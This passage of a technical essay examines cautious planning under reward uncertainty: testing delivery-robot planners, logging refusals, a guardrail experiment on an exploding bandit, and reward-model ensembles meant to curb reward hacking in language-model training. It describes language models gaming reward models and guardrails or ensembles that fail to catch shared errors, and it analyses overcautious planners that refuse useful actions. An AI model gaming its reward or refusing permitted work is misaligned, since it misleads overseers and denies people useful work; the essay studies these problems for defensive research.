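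A switched-off robot would be a useful addition to the comparison. In this example, it would match the worst-case planner in every column. If it also does so on a large and varied set of tasks, the planner is no more useful than a robot that does nothing.

A test that draws the true reward from the planner's own hypotheses makes any planner that relies on them look better than it is. Some tasks should therefore take the true reward from another source, such as a second designer, and some should use a true reward that is missing from the planner's list of hypotheses. These tasks would show, for example, how badly the mean planner does when the builder has underestimated the loss under H10.

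Detecting rare harms also requires many runs. If a planner causes no harm in n independent runs, the builder can be 95 percent confident only that the planner's harm rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with harm in about 3 percent of tasks.

### Logging the refusals

Whenever the planner chooses the null action, it should record the refused plan with the highest mean, the hypothesis under which that plan had its lowest value, the value itself, and the hypothesis's probability. The builder can then remove the hypothesis and run the planner again. In the delivery example, the entry for the New route would list H10, a value of −20 and a probability of 10 percent. Without H10, the robot takes the New route.

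The log can help the builder choose a repair. If one hypothesis blocks most of the refused plans, asking a person a single question may be enough. If a different sampled hypothesis blocks the plan each time, the prior may be too wide or the sample too large. If the blocking value is just below zero, like the Familiar route's −1 under H9, the builder should probably tolerate small losses. If the plan is still refused after the blocking hypothesis is removed, other hypotheses block it too, and it is better to ask about the plan itself than about each hypothesis.

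A planner that takes a separate minimum at each step may refuse a plan because of different hypotheses at different steps. In that case, the builder should log the hypothesis used at each step and check whether taking one minimum over the whole trajectory would also have led to refusal. If not, the planner refused because it combined hypotheses that cannot all be true.

The builder knows the true reward, so they can also mark each refusal right or wrong. Refusing the New route is right in one task out of ten, and so is refusing the Familiar route.

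### Changing one setting at a time

The sample count, the tail share and the reference point can each cause excessive caution, so the builder should vary them one at a time.

When varying the sample count, the builder should repeat each task with fresh samples, because a planner with few samples may act on one run and do nothing on the next. If adding samples keeps increasing inaction after harm has stopped falling, the extra samples only make the agent less useful.

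Varying the tail share requires a large sample. With 20 samples, the average over the worst 5 percent is just the minimum. A thousand samples would put 50 in the tail, so changing the tail share would change what the planner optimises, not just how noisy the estimate is.

The builder can test the effect of the reference point by making each familiar plan the reference in turn. In the delivery example, the worst-case planner always chose whichever plan was the reference. If this happens on most test tasks, the builder's choice of reference determines the outcome and the hypotheses hardly matter.

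The builder can plot mean value against harm for every setting, much as Brown and colleagues did for different values of λ in BROIL. If one setting does worse than another on both measures, the builder can discard it without deciding how much harm should count. Because the settings interact, the builder finally needs to test the remaining candidates in combination.

### Harmful and beneficial novelties

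A measure that counts only entries into lava, like Lavaland's, cannot show excessive caution, because a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. The test tasks should therefore include new surfaces that are harmful, some that make no difference, and some that provide useful shortcuts. In some tasks, waiting should also do harm, as with the parcel of urgent medicine.

The share of tasks in which a new route is bad can determine which planner scores higher on a test. Suppose the route gains 10 when it is good and loses 20 when it is bad. Taking it is better on average than staying if it is bad in fewer than a third of the tasks, and worse if it is bad in more than a third. A test designer could therefore make either planner look better by changing this share.

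A test can avoid this problem by reporting the share of harmful novelties that the agent refuses separately from the share of beneficial ones. A useful agent refuses a much larger share of the harmful novelties than of the beneficial ones, whereas a motionless robot refuses all of both and a reckless one refuses none of either.

A more pessimistic planner avoids both good and bad novelties more often, because it cannot tell them apart without evidence. To avoid more of the bad ones without also avoiding more of the good ones, the agent needs information, such as an answer from a person, a mentor's demonstration or a reliable resemblance to something familiar.

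### When refusing is right

Suppose a novel action gains g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, both measured against the best alternative. Its expected advantage is (1 − p)g − pL, so refusing it is right when

p > g / (g + L)

For example, suppose the designer rules out H9. The Familiar route is worth 2 for certain, so the New route gains 8 under H1 to H8 and loses 22 under H10. Refusing the New route is right if the probability of H10 is above 8/30, or about 27 percent. The nine remaining hypotheses are equally likely, so H10 has a probability of about 11 percent and the refusal is excessive.

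The threshold depends on the alternative the route is compared with. Compared with staying at the depot, the same route would gain 10 or lose 20, and the threshold would rise to 33 percent. A builder who compares every plan with the null action will therefore accept some novel actions that are worse than the agent's ordinary work.

A builder who counts harm more heavily can multiply L by a weight. With a weight of four, the threshold in the example falls to 8/96, or about 8 percent, and refusing becomes the right choice. When the feature is novel, the probability may be little more than a guess. The threshold is still useful because it turns a vague worry into a specific question. Without the added weight, the question is whether more than a quarter of surfaces like this one would be as bad as H10.

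### Guardrails on an exploding bandit

An experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the comparison of three planners and measures both reward and harm. The agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear in a hidden list. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at first, and each reward gives the agent evidence about which list is correct.

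An episode lasts at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the expected average reward of the best action, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues compare this with a company whose profits conflict with safety.

A guardrail checks each action before the agent can take it. It ranks the theories, here the possible lists, from most to least probable, and keeps theory n if

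P(n) ≥ α · (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n))

The guardrail then rejects the action if its probability of harm under any of these theories is above a limit C. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, and α is 0.1. The guardrail keeps the third theory, because 10 is more than a tenth of 95, the total of the first three. It drops the fourth, because 5 is less than a tenth of 100, the total of all four. A lower α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious. If the guardrail rejects every action, the episode ends, so stopping serves as the null action.

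The guarantee requires a very low α. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, that theory stays in the set throughout and the guardrail never underestimates the harm. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5 percent, α must be below about 0.00005. At that value the guardrail starts with all 1,024 theories, which is the full worst case. With α = 0.1 it starts with ten, and an arbitrary rule picks them because all the theories are tied.

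Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared this guardrail with two others. One averaged the probability of harm over all the theories, and the other knew the true theory. The results depended strongly on α:

- Near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. Raising the limit C did not help much, because the guardrail tended to overestimate harm.
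- In the middle, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average. Sometimes it had less reward and more deaths, and sometimes the reverse.
- Near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. The additional risk increased reward up to a point, but with C = 0.1 the agent often died too early to benefit.

Simple averaging did about as well as a moderate α, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a moderate α will combine safety with usefulness. C also has to be chosen carefully. Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent chance of dying overall. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, C would have to be about 0.002.

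A separate test found that the guardrail overestimated the true probability of harm much more often than the theory guaranteed, even when α was fairly high. But when an action's true probability of harm was 50 percent, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated it. Its overestimates were mostly for safer actions, so a single overall rate would make this guardrail look cautious even though it was too lenient about dangerous actions.

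The agent was unsure which actions gave high reward, but the definition of harm was fixed and known. The experiment therefore tests caution about unknown facts more directly than caution about what a designer intended. Bengio and colleagues list overcautiousness as the first open problem for their approach and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit it.

### Two penalties with opposite results

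Two experiments from 2026 subtracted a penalty for uncertainty when the agent chose its actions, and reached opposite results.

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms from comparisons between pairs of movements. During training, a bonus for uncertainty encouraged the planner to explore. In an additional test on four tasks, they turned the bonus into a penalty of the same form.

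| Task | Success without penalty | Success with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee machine's button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Open a tap | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Success fell on all four tasks, though the change for the tap is well within the margin of error. The penalty combined uncertainty about the learned reward, how the arm and objects would move, and long-term value. The experiment does not separate these, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from uncertainty about the reward. Nabail and colleagues normally test a learned policy without the planner, so part of the drop may come from switching to the planner rather than from the penalty. They speculate that their uncertainty estimates are useful for guiding exploration but a poor measure of risk.

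Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, found that penalizing uncertain estimates helped. In offline learning, the agent has a fixed set of past experience and cannot try anything new. Guo used this experience, along with data from related tasks, to estimate each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward from taking the action and then acting as well as possible. A Gaussian process gave a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each estimate. Guo compared two agents that used the same fitted model. The cautious agent chose the action with the highest μ − 0.75σ, while the other chose the action with the highest μ.

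| Observations per task | Gain from the penalty | Rare action chosen without penalty | Rare action chosen with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.053 | 49% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.042 | 43% | 23% |
| 80 | 0.034 | 29% | 13% |
| 120 | 0.021 | 12% | 3% |
| 170 | 0.004 | 2% | 0.1% |

With 30 observations, the penalty cut the average gap between the chosen action and the best one by about 45 percent. The gain shrank as more data made both agents better at recognising the rare action's value. Guo tested only one strength of penalty, and both agents had already used cautious estimates in training, so the table does not show the full effect of caution or how much caution is best.

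The uncertainty here was about what actions would do in the target task, so more data reduced it. Caution about a novel feature such as lava would not decrease in the same way.

Each experiment's design also favored one result. Guo gave the rare action a lower baseline value than the other three, so avoiding it was usually right. Nabail and colleagues measured only success at the task, so caution could lower the score but had no harm to prevent. Guo's test would be more informative if the rare action were the best one in half of the runs, which would show whether the penalty still helps.

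### The minimum over several reward models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score the language model's answers. With enough training, the language model learns to give answers that score well but are not good. One defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Recent experiments suggest that this defence is unreliable, though few of them isolate its effect on usefulness.

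Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared their method with others, including an ensemble that gives each answer the lowest of four reward models' scores. They used a larger "gold" model in place of human judgement to measure true quality throughout training. Under most of the comparison methods, the reward models' scores kept rising while quality suffered. Dai and colleagues attribute the weakness of ensembles to errors that all the members share on unfamiliar answers. They add that ensembles also lower the scores of familiar answers, which can prevent the language model from finding the best of them.

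Their own method applies the worst case more selectively. It assigns the lowest possible value only to words or word fragments that the reward model's training data would not support in that position. This produced the highest quality in their experiments, but it still rules out unfamiliar answers, whether they are good or bad.

A comparison by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the drawback of such a ban more clearly. They trained small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to summarise text and follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model preferred to a person's. "Variance penalty" is the average of three reward models minus a penalty for their disagreement, which is related to taking their minimum but not the same. "Ellipsoid" is AdvPO, described earlier,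 which plans for the worst reward in an ellipsoid. "Familiar only" is Dai and colleagues' method.

| Task and model size | Before training | No caution | Variance penalty | Ellipsoid | Familiar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 40.4 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 50.0 |
| Summaries, 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 63.1 |
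| Instructions, 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Instructions, 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 |

On summaries, training without caution improved every model, and adding the variance penalty lowered the result each time. On instructions, training without caution made both models worse than before. The variance penalty kept them close to where they had started, which was better here than acting on a misleading reward. The ban on unfamiliar text helped the two smallest summarisation models but lowered the largest one's score by almost 27 points. Some of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

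Ono and colleagues argue that using one worst case for all answers penalises reliable and unreliable scores alike. They instead measure, for each answer, how much the reward model would have to change before an above-average answer became below average, or the reverse. Answers whose ranking could easily flip have less influence on training, or the opposite influence. This method did better than training without caution in five of the six settings, and slightly worse in the other. But they tuned every method using its results under the gold model, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

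*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* helps to explain why the variance penalty can be so costly. Its formula scores an answer by

−β log( mean of exp(−r/β) )

where r is the reward under each model. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. The variance penalty is an approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and it can go too far. For the delivery robot's New route with β = 1, the exact formula gives −17.7, while the approximation gives −35.3, although no hypothesis puts the value below −20. A planner's log should flag any score below the minimum, since this means that the penalty is more pessimistic than the worst case. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

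Similar errors are a problem for any method that relies on disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. For J models, the average score has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

while the expected disagreement is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J. Suppose four models have a shared variance of 4 and an individual variance of 1. Their disagreement is only 0.75, but the error variance of their average is 4.25. If the shared variance were 0 and the individual variance 4, they would disagree four times as much, yet the error variance would be only 1.

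Taking the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models does not remove the error they share, because that error raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The ensemble can therefore be too cautious about answers that its models happen to disagree on, and not cautious enough about a flaw they all miss. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the models' scores alone, because the same scores would result if the answers really were as good as the scores indicate.

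Detecting an error shared by all the models requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors of its own. If the builder uses a single noisy judge in place of the true reward, the judge's errors look exactly like a shared error. Two judges with independent errors solve this problem, because only the models' errors appear in both comparisons. Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separately trained model, since two closely related language models may make the same mistakes.
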